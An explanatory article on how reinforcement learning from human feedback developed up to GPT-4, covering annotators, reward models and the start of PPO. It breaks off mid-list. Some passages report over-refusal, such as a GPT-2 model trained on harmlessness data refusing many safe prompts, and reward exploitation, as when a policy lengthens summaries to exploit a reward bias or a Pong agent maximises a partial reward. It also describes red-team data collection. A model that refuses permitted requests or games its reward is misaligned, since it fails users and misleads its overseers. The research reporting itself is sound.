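# Reinforcement learning from human feedback up to GPT-4: how it worked, why annotators disagreed, and what it did to capability

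## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is and how it reached GPT-4

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that it could work with modern neural networks, using video games and simulated robots. OpenAI and Anthropic later applied it to language models, which generate text. OpenAI used it to train both ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) before their release.

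The method responds to a mismatch in how language models learn. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. This first stage of training is called pre-training, and GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was pre-trained mostly on text from the internet. When a base model is given some starting text, called the prompt, it responds with whatever is likely to come next. If the prompt is a question, an answer is likely, but so is another question.

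A small example comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of a model named InstructGPT. OpenAI gave GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with four more requests: to explain gravity to a 6-year-old, then relativity, then the big bang, then evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that had gone through RLHF, produced one sentence about people going to the moon and sending back pictures. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the reason in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): GPT-3 is guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt stood on a random webpage. On a webpage, a line like that could easily belong to a list of exercises. (In the Axios version GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity and relativity. Fortune (2022) had it right: the model writes further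 requests and explains nothing.)

OpenAI picked this sample to make a point, but it shows only that GPT-3 did not treat the prompt as a request. GPT-3 might still have been able to explain the moon landing, since users could often get it to do a task by wording the prompt carefully or starting it with a few worked examples. The sample is therefore evidence about conversational capability, which is the ability to understand a plain request and give the useful response without special prompting. It is not evidence about task capability, which is the ability to get right answers on problems when the prompt makes the format clear.

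The obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on good responses written by people. This helps, but it still trains the model to match human text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. The model also learns to imitate bad examples along with good ones. In addition, people can often recognise good work that they could not produce themselves. RLHF therefore adds people's judgements of responses a model has already produced.

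*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step method used for InstructGPT. First, annotators (people whom the company pays to write or judge responses) write good responses to a set of prompts, and the researchers train the base model on these through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Second, annotators look at several responses to the same prompt and mark which are better. Each judgement that one response beats another is called a comparison, and the researchers use the comparisons to train a separate model, the reward model, to give any response a single score that predicts what annotators would prefer. The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO)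 adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A deduction from the score, the KL penalty, grows as the policy moves away from the SFT model, which discourages the policy from drifting into text unlike the text the reward model was trained on. The method saves money because people don't judge any responses during the third step.

### The 2017 experiment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback was applied to language late in its development. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward in a video game can be the score, but nobody knows quite how to write down a reward for scrambling an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was aimed at tasks of this kind. A person could in principle watch the agent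 and give the reward directly, but such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to watch all of it would be too expensive.

Their solution was to have the person teach a second neural network, which then supplied the reward. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and learned from the rewards that the second network predicted. The software cut clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and sent them in pairs to a person, who marked one as better, called a tie, or declined to compare them. The second network kept retraining on all the answers so far. Others had worked on learning from preferences for years, and Christiano and colleagues credited them at length, but claimed to have scaled the approach up. The closest earlier algorithm had handled continuous motion with four degrees of freedom, while their simulated robots in 2017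 had dozens.

The contractors read one or two sentences about each task and typically spent three to five seconds comparing each pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to perform nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each, though most agents learned a good deal. In Qbert, the agent trained on real human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because a second or two of that game is hard to understand. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human feedback beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car.

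Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human labour, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, so there was little to gain from reducing human labour further. They also tried behaviours that had no existing reward function. A simulated robot called the Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

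Some of these numbers are uncertain because each result with real human feedback comes from a single training run, and on two of the robotics tasks one of the researchers gave the feedback instead of the contractors. However, the saving in human effort was about a thousandfold, which is too large for that kind of noise to explain.

In a variant of the experiment, the researchers gathered all the comparisons from a simulated judge at the start of training and none afterwards. At Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the volleys never ended. The second network had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent had maximised that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

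### From continuing text to ChatGPT

Two years later, a group at OpenAI applied the method to a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Instead of comparing video clips, annotators picked the best of four continuations of a passage. The model learned a cheerful or vividly descriptive style from 5,000 such choices, and annotators preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Summarization used 60,000 choices and worked less well. The models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that some annotators were looking for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy.

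Others had already used human feedback on language. Ziegler and colleagues cited earlier work that used people's ratings in translation and dialogue, and a concurrent project on summaries. Their contribution was to use a large pre-trained model both as the policy and as the starting point of the reward model. They also kept the KL penalty from earlier work. Because annotators judged only the style, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

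The 2020 summarisation project used only Reddit posts and was more thorough than the 2019 project. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons and trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They also kept in much closer touch with their annotators, whose idea of quality in the 2019 project had not matched the researchers' own. They trained a supervised model, then a reward model, and then applied PPO, the same order that InstructGPT later followed. Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large with supervised training alone.

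InstructGPT was trained on a wider range of requests. OpenAI announced it in January 2022 and published the paper in March. The prompts came mainly from customers of OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside programmers use its models, and could be about anything. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, about an eighth were open questions, and the rest included brainstorming, chat and rewriting. Forty contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the training fits GPT-3 to the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the contractors and the researchers, and did not claim that it captured "human values" in any broader sense.

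InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's API, and the company described this as the first time its alignment research had gone into a product. According to a footnote in the 2022 announcement, the models that customers used were trained with the same human data as the ones in the paper, but with "a similar but slightly different training method".

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) appeared a month after the InstructGPT paper. It describes an assistant that Anthropic trained without the first of the three steps, supervised training on human-written demonstrations. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two responses at every turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the better response. In others they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked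 the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues also used context distillation, which they likened to simple prompting, but they considered only the feedback collection, reward model training and reinforcement learning essential. They updated the models about once a week and had crowdworkers compare responses from the new versions, which was roughly the approach the Pong result had supported.

ChatGPT stayed closer to InstructGPT. OpenAI described the two as siblings, trained with the same methods but on data collected slightly differently. For ChatGPT's demonstrations, human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of whole conversations, and could look at a model's suggestions as they wrote.

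### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI pre-trained the model to predict the next token and then fine-tuned it with RLHF. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld further details about the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method.

OpenAI did publish some details of how it trained GPT-4. In the system card, a companion document about the model's risks, it outlined the same three steps: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations, a reward model that predicts the average annotator's preference, and reinforcement learning with PPO. It added that it could steer the model by instructing contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. On its GPT-4 research page, OpenAI wrote that it had applied the same process as with GPT-3.5, the model behind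 ChatGPT. On a product page, it said it had used more human feedback than before, some of it from ChatGPT users. In the launch statement, which Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, OpenAI said it had spent six months aligning the model.

The technical report describes one addition to RLHF in some detail. According to OpenAI, models could still give advice on crimes or refuse innocent requests after RLHF, and this could happen when the instructions to annotators left too much unspecified. So for safety-related prompts, OpenAI added a second source of reward that did not depend on annotators comparing responses. GPT-4 used a set of rules written by people to classify each response, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. The model being trained earned reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing requests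 that OpenAI knew to be safe.

OpenAI has therefore disclosed the order of the steps, but not the number of annotators, the number of comparisons, the size of the reward model or the strength of the KL penalty. The report's list of contributors credits a reward model lead and a human data lead, but the report barely describes their work. Any account of the mechanics has to rely on the papers on summaries, on InstructGPT and on Anthropic's assistant, and assume that GPT-4's training was similar. OpenAI's own statements support that assumption for the sequence of steps but not for amounts or settings, and the InstructGPT footnote is a reason not to assume that those carried over unchanged.

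## Collecting human judgements of model responses

OpenAI needed prompts before it could collect judgements of responses, but it had few of the right kind at the start of the InstructGPT project. API customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain requests, presumably because it handled them badly, so Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to write prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some gave an instruction with several worked examples, and others matched a use that someone had described when applying for API access. OpenAI trained a first model on the contractors' answers and released it to customers as a beta in early 2021.

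After that, customers supplied most of the prompts through the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they wrote. OpenAI left out prompts from customers' finished products because informed consent was harder to get for those. It took at most about 200 prompts from each customer, dropped prompts that began with the same long passage as another, and removed training prompts that contained personal information. Over 96% of the data was in English.

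The prompts went into three datasets, one for each step of training:

| Dataset | Training prompts | Written by contractors | From API customers | What annotators added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of several responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts in the SFT set, though the conference version of the paper by Ouyang and colleagues mentions only "a small number of labeler-written prompts". Customers' requests therefore shaped InstructGPT mainly through the rankings and PPO. The count of 11,295 contractor-written prompts overstates how many instructions contractors wrote, because when a contractor wrote one instruction with several worked examples, OpenAI turned it into several training items by showing the model different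 selections of the examples. Half of the responses to contractor-written prompts were 18 tokens or fewer, or about a dozen words.

Those customers were also an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted API users from a waitlist that started with its own employees.

### Choosing and instructing the annotators

OpenAI found its contractors, about 40 in all, through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, defined as text likely to stir strong negative feelings, and ranked several responses by quality. OpenAI compared both sets of answers with its researchers' own. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7. Finally, they listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could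 not legally hire by demographic group, but it hoped this question would help it build a team that covered many groups. It looked for roughly 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the writing, but it treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgement.

Three of the four parts of the screening measured candidates against the opinions of OpenAI's researchers. This helps to exclude careless people, but it also excludes careful people who disagree with the researchers, and a low score doesn't show which kind of person a candidate is. After hiring, the researchers trained the contractors, wrote the instructions, revised them during the project, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. This is why Ouyang and colleagues counted themselves among the people whose preferences the model had learned.

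The instructions called for helpful, truthful and harmless responses, and explained each word with examples. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, in clear language, without rambling or assuming that "football" means the American game. A truthful response does not invent details in a summary, and rejects the premise if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A harmless response avoids abusive language, bias against particular groups, bad real-world advice and the promotion of illegal activity, among other things.

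These aims can conflict, and OpenAI gave its annotators opposite orders of priority at different stages. When they labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. Annotators were still supposed to choose a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as giving medical advice or assessing a loan application. In borderline cases, they were supposed to consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. The instructions in the paper's appendix are for the final evaluation, so they are a poor guide to how annotators made the trade-off in the training data.

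If a user asks for a batch of fake product reviews, annotators following the training rule should rank the most convincing reviews highest, while those following the evaluation rule should prefer a response that declines. OpenAI started with helpfulness because training a model to refuse meant deciding what it should refuse, the right answer differed between applications, and the model might learn to refuse innocent requests as well. But the researchers also said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. The resulting models followed instructions in most cases, even if that could lead to harm, and the researchers listed this as perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

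Smaller details in the instructions may also have affected how models responded. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, and the researchers suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what the model knew.

### Ranking responses and rating them

For each prompt in the reward model set, an annotator ranked four to nine responses from best to worst, most of them written by SFT models. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. Across 33,207 prompts, this makes between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before OpenAI discarded the ties.

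Ranking is efficient because the annotator reads each response only once but produces many comparisons. However, the 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine responses are far from independent. Each response appears in eight of them, so an annotator who misreads one response can get all eight wrong. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so it had little chance of catching such errors. When it did check agreement between contractors, they agreed about 73% of the time.

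A developer could instead ask annotators to rate each response on an absolute scale, as Google did for LaMDA, its 2022 dialogue model, according to Bai and colleagues. Comparisons don't require annotators to share a scale. One person's 5 out of 7 may be another's 6, but both can still say which of two responses is better. However, a rating records whether a response is any good, whereas the preferred response in a comparison may only be the better of two bad ones.

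OpenAI also collected ratings, but used them for evaluation. Annotators rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contained made-up facts or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. At one stage they also judged whether a response was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped that question because it required too much guessing about how the text would be used. Toxic text, for example, is harmful in a chatbot but useful for building a toxicity filter.

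The models' average ratings largely matched the results of the head-to-head comparisons, which suggests that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little for deciding which of two models is better. This is weaker evidence about training, because a reward model has to learn from individual judgements, while differences between strict and lenient annotators even out in an average over many responses. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that comparisons were the most efficient kind of feedback, and suggested that annotators might edit responses or write criticisms of them instead.

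### Anthropic's live conversations

InstructGPT's annotators judged answers to other people's questions. They had to infer what the user wanted from the prompt alone, without knowing where it came from, and skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. A response that looked right to them might not have been what the user wanted.

Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by having the crowdworker who wrote each message choose between the two responses. The conversation then continued from the chosen response. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers could also show how strongly they preferred one response. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

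The drawback is that Anthropic's workers were paid to think of something to ask, whereas OpenAI's customers had at least chosen to use the product. Live conversation also made it harder to check the quality of the annotators' work. Researchers usually do this by carefully labelling a small set of examples, giving the same examples to every annotator and seeing whose labels match their own. This was harder in open-ended chat because each worker saw different responses to different questions, and Anthropic kept changing the models.

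Anthropic tried having workers review one another's conversations. It found that workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because better conversations made it harder to choose between the responses. Filtering by agreement could have removed some of the most useful workers. Instead, the researchers spot-checked the conversations of their most prolific workers, conjecturing that people who write well and keep a discussion interesting are also good judges of responses. In the one check of this conjecture they reported, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of choices, which Bai and colleagues called poor.

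Anthropic mostly left its workers to decide what counted as helpful or harmful, hoping that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter supervision. It did warn them about dishonesty. One page of instructions gave the example of a user who asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta and gets the answer $317. The model had no way of knowing the price, and Anthropic told workers never to reward such a response. The instructions also warned that the model invented web addresses, but workers often preferred responses with dead links.

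OpenAI and Anthropic relied mainly on similar numbers of people, with perhaps fewer at Anthropic, even though OpenAI had a small trained team and Anthropic a large crowd. OpenAI kept its team small so that it could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. Anthropic surveyed 143 workers but found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. It kept a select group of around 30, talked to them daily on Slack and discussed hard cases with them. The companies differed more in how they selected people, because OpenAI tested for agreement with its researchers and Anthropic did not.

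### Helpfulness and harmlessness as separate data

Anthropic kept conversations in which workers asked for help separate from red teaming conversations, in which they deliberately attacked a model to expose its faults. It collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

Under this arrangement, no worker has to weigh a useful answer against a dangerous one. The researchers can set the balance later by changing how much of each dataset they use, whereas OpenAI had set it in the instructions before labelling began. The two datasets do conflict. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model mainly on one, it did much worse than chance on the other.

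Bai and colleagues regretted having red-teaming workers pick the more harmful response, because the conversation continued from that response and became more harmful with each choice. This suited Anthropic's research into attacks, since workers could find out how harmful a model's responses would get, but it left few good replies to harmful requests for a model to learn from. Bai and colleagues advised anyone training a harmless model to have workers choose the better response instead.

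### Who the annotators were

Nineteen of OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors answered an anonymous survey. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian and about a third as white. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. In this sample, 22% is only about four people, and the demographics of the contractors who didn't respond could have been quite different.

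The same 19 people were content with the work. All agreed that the instructions were clear, and about 90% agreed that the pay was fair. Nobody said the pay was unfair, though nearly a third found the task repetitive. OpenAI was the client and the survey was voluntary, so unhappy contractors may have been less likely to reply.

Anthropic recruited workers in the United States, mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and to a lesser extent through Upwork. It had tried international workers, but spot checks suggested that their data was considerably worse. Of the 28 select workers who answered a survey, 68% were white and 71% had a degree. Of 115 others, who mostly did red teaming, 82% were white. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which describes a related Anthropic project with 324 workers, reports that Mechanical Turk workers earned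 $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could do at least two sets an hour, while Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

None of these groups resembled the public that would use the models. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this about their annotators, and *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledges the same about Google's crowdworkers, among whom people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. Some later disclosures are vaguer. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their models, quotes Anthropic's statement for Claude 3 that several outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, who choose between responses, evaluate them and test for weaknesses. The statement for Claude 4 is similar.

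### What an audit found in Anthropic's data

The rankings OpenAI collected for the InstructGPT paper have stayed private, but Anthropic published its comparisons. By late 2024, other researchers had cited Anthropic's dataset over 1,000 times and used it to train more than 200 models. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still calls it a standard benchmark.

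Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited a random tenth of the dataset's harmlessness data, about 4,200 conversations. They read the response marked as more harmless in each pair. Only 11.8% of these responses refused on safety grounds or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and had been preferred because the alternative was worse.

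The audit shows this weakness of comparisons in real data. The workers were asked which response was worse, so even if they chose correctly every time, as they may well have, their labels don't show that the other response was good. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the auditors did the labelling themselves and only one person read each conversation. But the acceptable share is so low that a second reader would be unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

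Because harm was left undefined, some workers tried to draw the model into violent crime while others asked what it would write in alphabet soup, and both count equally in the dataset. Words for groups of people were also unevenly spread, with "Muslim" and "Jewish" appearing more often in the harmlessness prompts, and "old", "young" and "American" in the helpfulness prompts.

To see what a model would learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models on it using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The models trained on the helpfulness data alone refused almost nothing. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 61% of unsafe prompts, but also 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe prompts naming African Americans, compared with 20% of those about older people. The word "sorry" appeared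 in 20% of its outputs, often because it claimed not to understand, like the failed responses that had won so many comparisons.

The researchers suspected that the models had learned to link the names of groups with harm, so they removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms and retrained the models. The GPT-2 version then refused 23% of safe prompts, down from 34%. A second model improved less, and the third did not improve. All three also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so some of the improvement may have come from a general drop in refusals rather than from breaking that link.

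## Turning comparisons into a reward model

InstructGPT's annotators ranked somewhere between 130,000 and 300,000 responses. During reinforcement learning, each policy generated another 256,000 in batches of 512, and PPO could not update the policy until a whole batch had been scored. If people rather than a reward model had given the scores, OpenAI would have had to stop each training run 500 times and wait for them. It would also have had to pay for new judgements on every run, and Ouyang and colleagues compared six policies (three sizes, each in two versions). The gap between the number of human judgements and the number of training responses was larger in the 2019 project, where Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 choices for a task but trained the policy on two million responses.

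A reward model supplies the scores automatically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can test it on its own because it is separate from the policy. OpenAI also used its reward model to choose between versions of the SFT model. The reward model's scores predicted human preferences better than the usual test of how well a model fits held-out text. Two of the researchers held a competition to find the best introductory text for getting GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the text with the highest reward model score won.

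The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Normally, that layer turns the network's internal representation of the text into a probability for every possible next token. OpenAI replaced it with a layer that outputs a single score for the whole response. Starting from a language model helps because judging text requires understanding it. Which language model seems to matter less. Mostly for historical reasons, OpenAI started its final reward model from a version of GPT-3 that had extra training on public language datasets, but starting from plain GPT-3 or an SFT model gave similar results.

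### From scores to probabilities

Annotators provide choices, not scores, so training needs a formula that connects the two. OpenAI used the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also works for ranking sports teams. Each item has a hidden strength, which is a positive number. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the probability that a judge prefers A is A's share of the total:

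P(A preferred to B) = a / (a + b)

With strengths of 3 and 1, for example, the judge prefers A three times out of four.

A neural network can output negative numbers, which wouldn't work as strengths. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard solution, which is to make each strength the exponential of a score, so that a = exp(r_A) and b = exp(r_B). The exponential of any number is positive. Substituting these into the formula, and then dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A), gives:

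P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, written σ(r_A − r_B). It turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, 1 gives 0.73, and 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

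### The loss, and one update

Training needs a measure of how badly the current scores fit the annotators' choices. This measure is the loss, and training adjusts the reward model to make it smaller. Ouyang and colleagues give the following loss for InstructGPT, with N here standing for the number of pairs:

loss(θ) = −(1/N) E_D[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

The symbols mean:

- θ: the parameters of the reward model, which training adjusts
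- x: the prompt
- y_w and y_l: the response the annotator preferred and the one the annotator rejected (w for winner, l for loser)
- r_θ(x, y): the score that the reward model gives to response y to prompt x
- σ: the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into the predicted probability of the annotator's choice
- log: the natural logarithm, which is zero for a probability of 1 and increasingly negative for smaller ones, hence the minus sign in front
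- D and E_D: the dataset of comparisons, and an average over it
- N: the number of pairs from one prompt, at most 36

Dividing by N looks redundant because E_D is already an average. OpenAI most likely added up the losses for all the pairs from one prompt, divided by the number of pairs, and then averaged over prompts. A prompt with 36 comparisons would then have the same weight as a prompt with six.

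Suppose the reward model scores two responses at 1.2 and 0.4, and the annotator preferred the first. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of this choice was σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. Training adjusts the scores using the slope of the loss, which for each score has a size of 1 minus the predicted probability, or 0.31. This pushes the first score up and the second down with equal strength.

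If the annotator instead preferred the second response, the difference is −0.8, the reward model gave that choice a probability of only 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training moves the score of 0.4 up and the score of 1.2 down, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.69. A choice the reward model predicted badly therefore has more than twice the effect of one it predicted fairly well.

Training changes the network's parameters in very small steps, and the scores change as a result, though not by 0.31 or 0.69. The same parameters produce every score, so each update also shifts the scores of responses that no annotator has seen. This is how the reward model comes to score new text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward. Logistic regression is a standard way of predicting yes-or-no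 outcomes.

### Only differences have meaning

Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also have differed by 0.8, giving the same probability, loss and push. The comparisons therefore can't determine whether a response should score 1 or 101. Neither a high score nor winning a comparison shows that a response is good.

Annotators only compared responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for just one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. If a poem scores 2 and an answer to a maths question scores 1, nothing in the data shows that the poem is better.

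OpenAI set a zero point by shifting all the scores so that the annotators' own written responses averaged 0. A positive score then meant that a response scored higher than the average annotator-written one. Stiennon and colleagues had done the same with the human-written summaries in their dataset.

The size of the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability. Doubling the scores in the example would raise the difference to 1.6 and the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83. If annotators choose one kind of response over another 90% of the time, the best-fitting difference is about 2.2. If they are more evenly split, it is smaller.

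### Keeping a prompt's comparisons together

OpenAI first shuffled all the comparisons together and trained the reward model on them. The model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. This happened because pairs from the same ranking shared responses, so the network could update on one response up to eight times in that pass.

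OpenAI solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single item in a batch. The network scores each of the nine responses once and uses those scores to calculate the loss for all 36 pairs. This takes much less computing, and Ouyang and colleagues report that the reward model stopped overfitting and became much more accurate on held-out comparisons. Each update used a batch of 64 prompts, or up to 2,304 comparisons, so one pass through the dataset took about 520 updates. OpenAI stopped after one pass because further passes quickly made the model worse on held-out data. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by up to 50% made little difference.

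### Why the reward model had 6 billion parameters

In the summarisation project, the reward model was the same size as the policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained one reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it for policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, states that the reward model is usually much smaller than the policy.

One reason was that a smaller reward model and value function needed less computation. PPO uses four networks: the policy, an unchanged copy of the starting model for calculating the KL penalty, the reward model, and a value function, which predicts how much reward a response will earn. If each had 175 billion parameters, the total would have been 700 billion. With a reward model and value function of 6 billion each, the total was 362 billion.

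The other reason was that reward models with 175 billion parameters were less stable to train, though they could potentially fit held-out comparisons better. Stability mattered more because OpenAI also used the trained reward model as the starting point for the value function. The smaller models trained reliably at a wide range of learning rates, and in preliminary experiments they produced equally strong policies. Using the same reward model throughout also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

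A larger reward model might still have been more accurate. When Stiennon and colleagues tested reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters, doubling the size raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 1.1 for doubling the data. Going from 6 billion to 175 billion parameters, nearly five doublings, would probably add less than the almost nine points this trend implies, because their 6.7-billion-parameter model was already approaching the accuracy of a single person. In a test with InstructGPT's annotators, reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by the people they had learned from, which is about how often those people agreed with one another, and slightly fewer of the choices made by new people.

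### One scale of quality, plus chance

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula a second way, which makes its main assumption easier to see. It assumes each response has a fixed quality score. When an annotator compares two responses, the difference they perceive is the true difference plus random noise from a bell-shaped distribution, and they choose whichever response seems better. If the noise is logistic with a scale of 1, the probability of choosing A is σ(r_A − r_B). The formula therefore assumes that all annotators share a single scale of quality and that any departure from it is due to chance.

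Random errors average out with enough data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test in which random noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels. The results still followed the trend that the researchers' theory predicted, though slightly less closely, and they suggested that noisy labels simply require more comparisons. But the simulated annotators made exactly the kind of errors the formula assumes. If real annotators share a consistent bias, collecting more of their comparisons will teach the reward model that bias more precisely.

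Annotators may also make more mistakes in easy cases than the formula predicts. When two scores differ by 5, the formula gives less than a 1% chance that an annotator picks the worse response. Christiano and colleagues thought that people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is, so they assumed that annotators choose at random 10% of the time. InstructGPT's published loss doesn't include this assumption, so one careless click on an obvious pair pushes the scores in the wrong direction with nearly the maximum force of 1.

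Assuming a single scale also rules out circular preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the formula assumes there are no such preferences and no differences between annotators, and that real preferences often violate these assumptions. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), circles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. Someone might prefer a thorough answer to a brief one because it covers more, the brief answer to a funny one because it is more accurate, and the funny answer to the thorough one because it is less tedious. No set of three scores can reproduce those choices. InstructGPT's data could hardly have revealed such a case, because an annotator can't record a circle when ranking responses from best to worst, and usually only one person ranked each set.

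The formula can still be a useful approximation. *RLHF Deciphered* cites a reward model, trained only on helpfulness comparisons, whose predicted probabilities closely matched how often people made each choice. Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model could also detect small changes in meaning. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

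But a single score can reward the wrong features. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if most of the preferred responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, a reward model may give more weight to detail or politeness even where they are irrelevant. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar bias towards length. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. A policy can exploit this bias by writing longer summaries.

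## Updating the model against the reward model

Once a reward model can score any response, the last step is to train the policy to write higher-scoring ones. OpenAI used PPO, a general algorithm that its researchers had developed on simulated robots and Atari games. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a stable method that could be implemented by adding a few lines of code to a simpler one. When PPO trains a language model, each token the model writes is treated as an action, as each movement is for a robot.

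### From prompt to advantage

The policy starts as a copy of an SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues trained this one for two passes over the demonstrations, compared with 16 for the SFT model they evaluated, and mixed in 10% pre-training text. A step of PPO then goes as follows, with invented numbers:

1. The software draws a customer's prompt at random.
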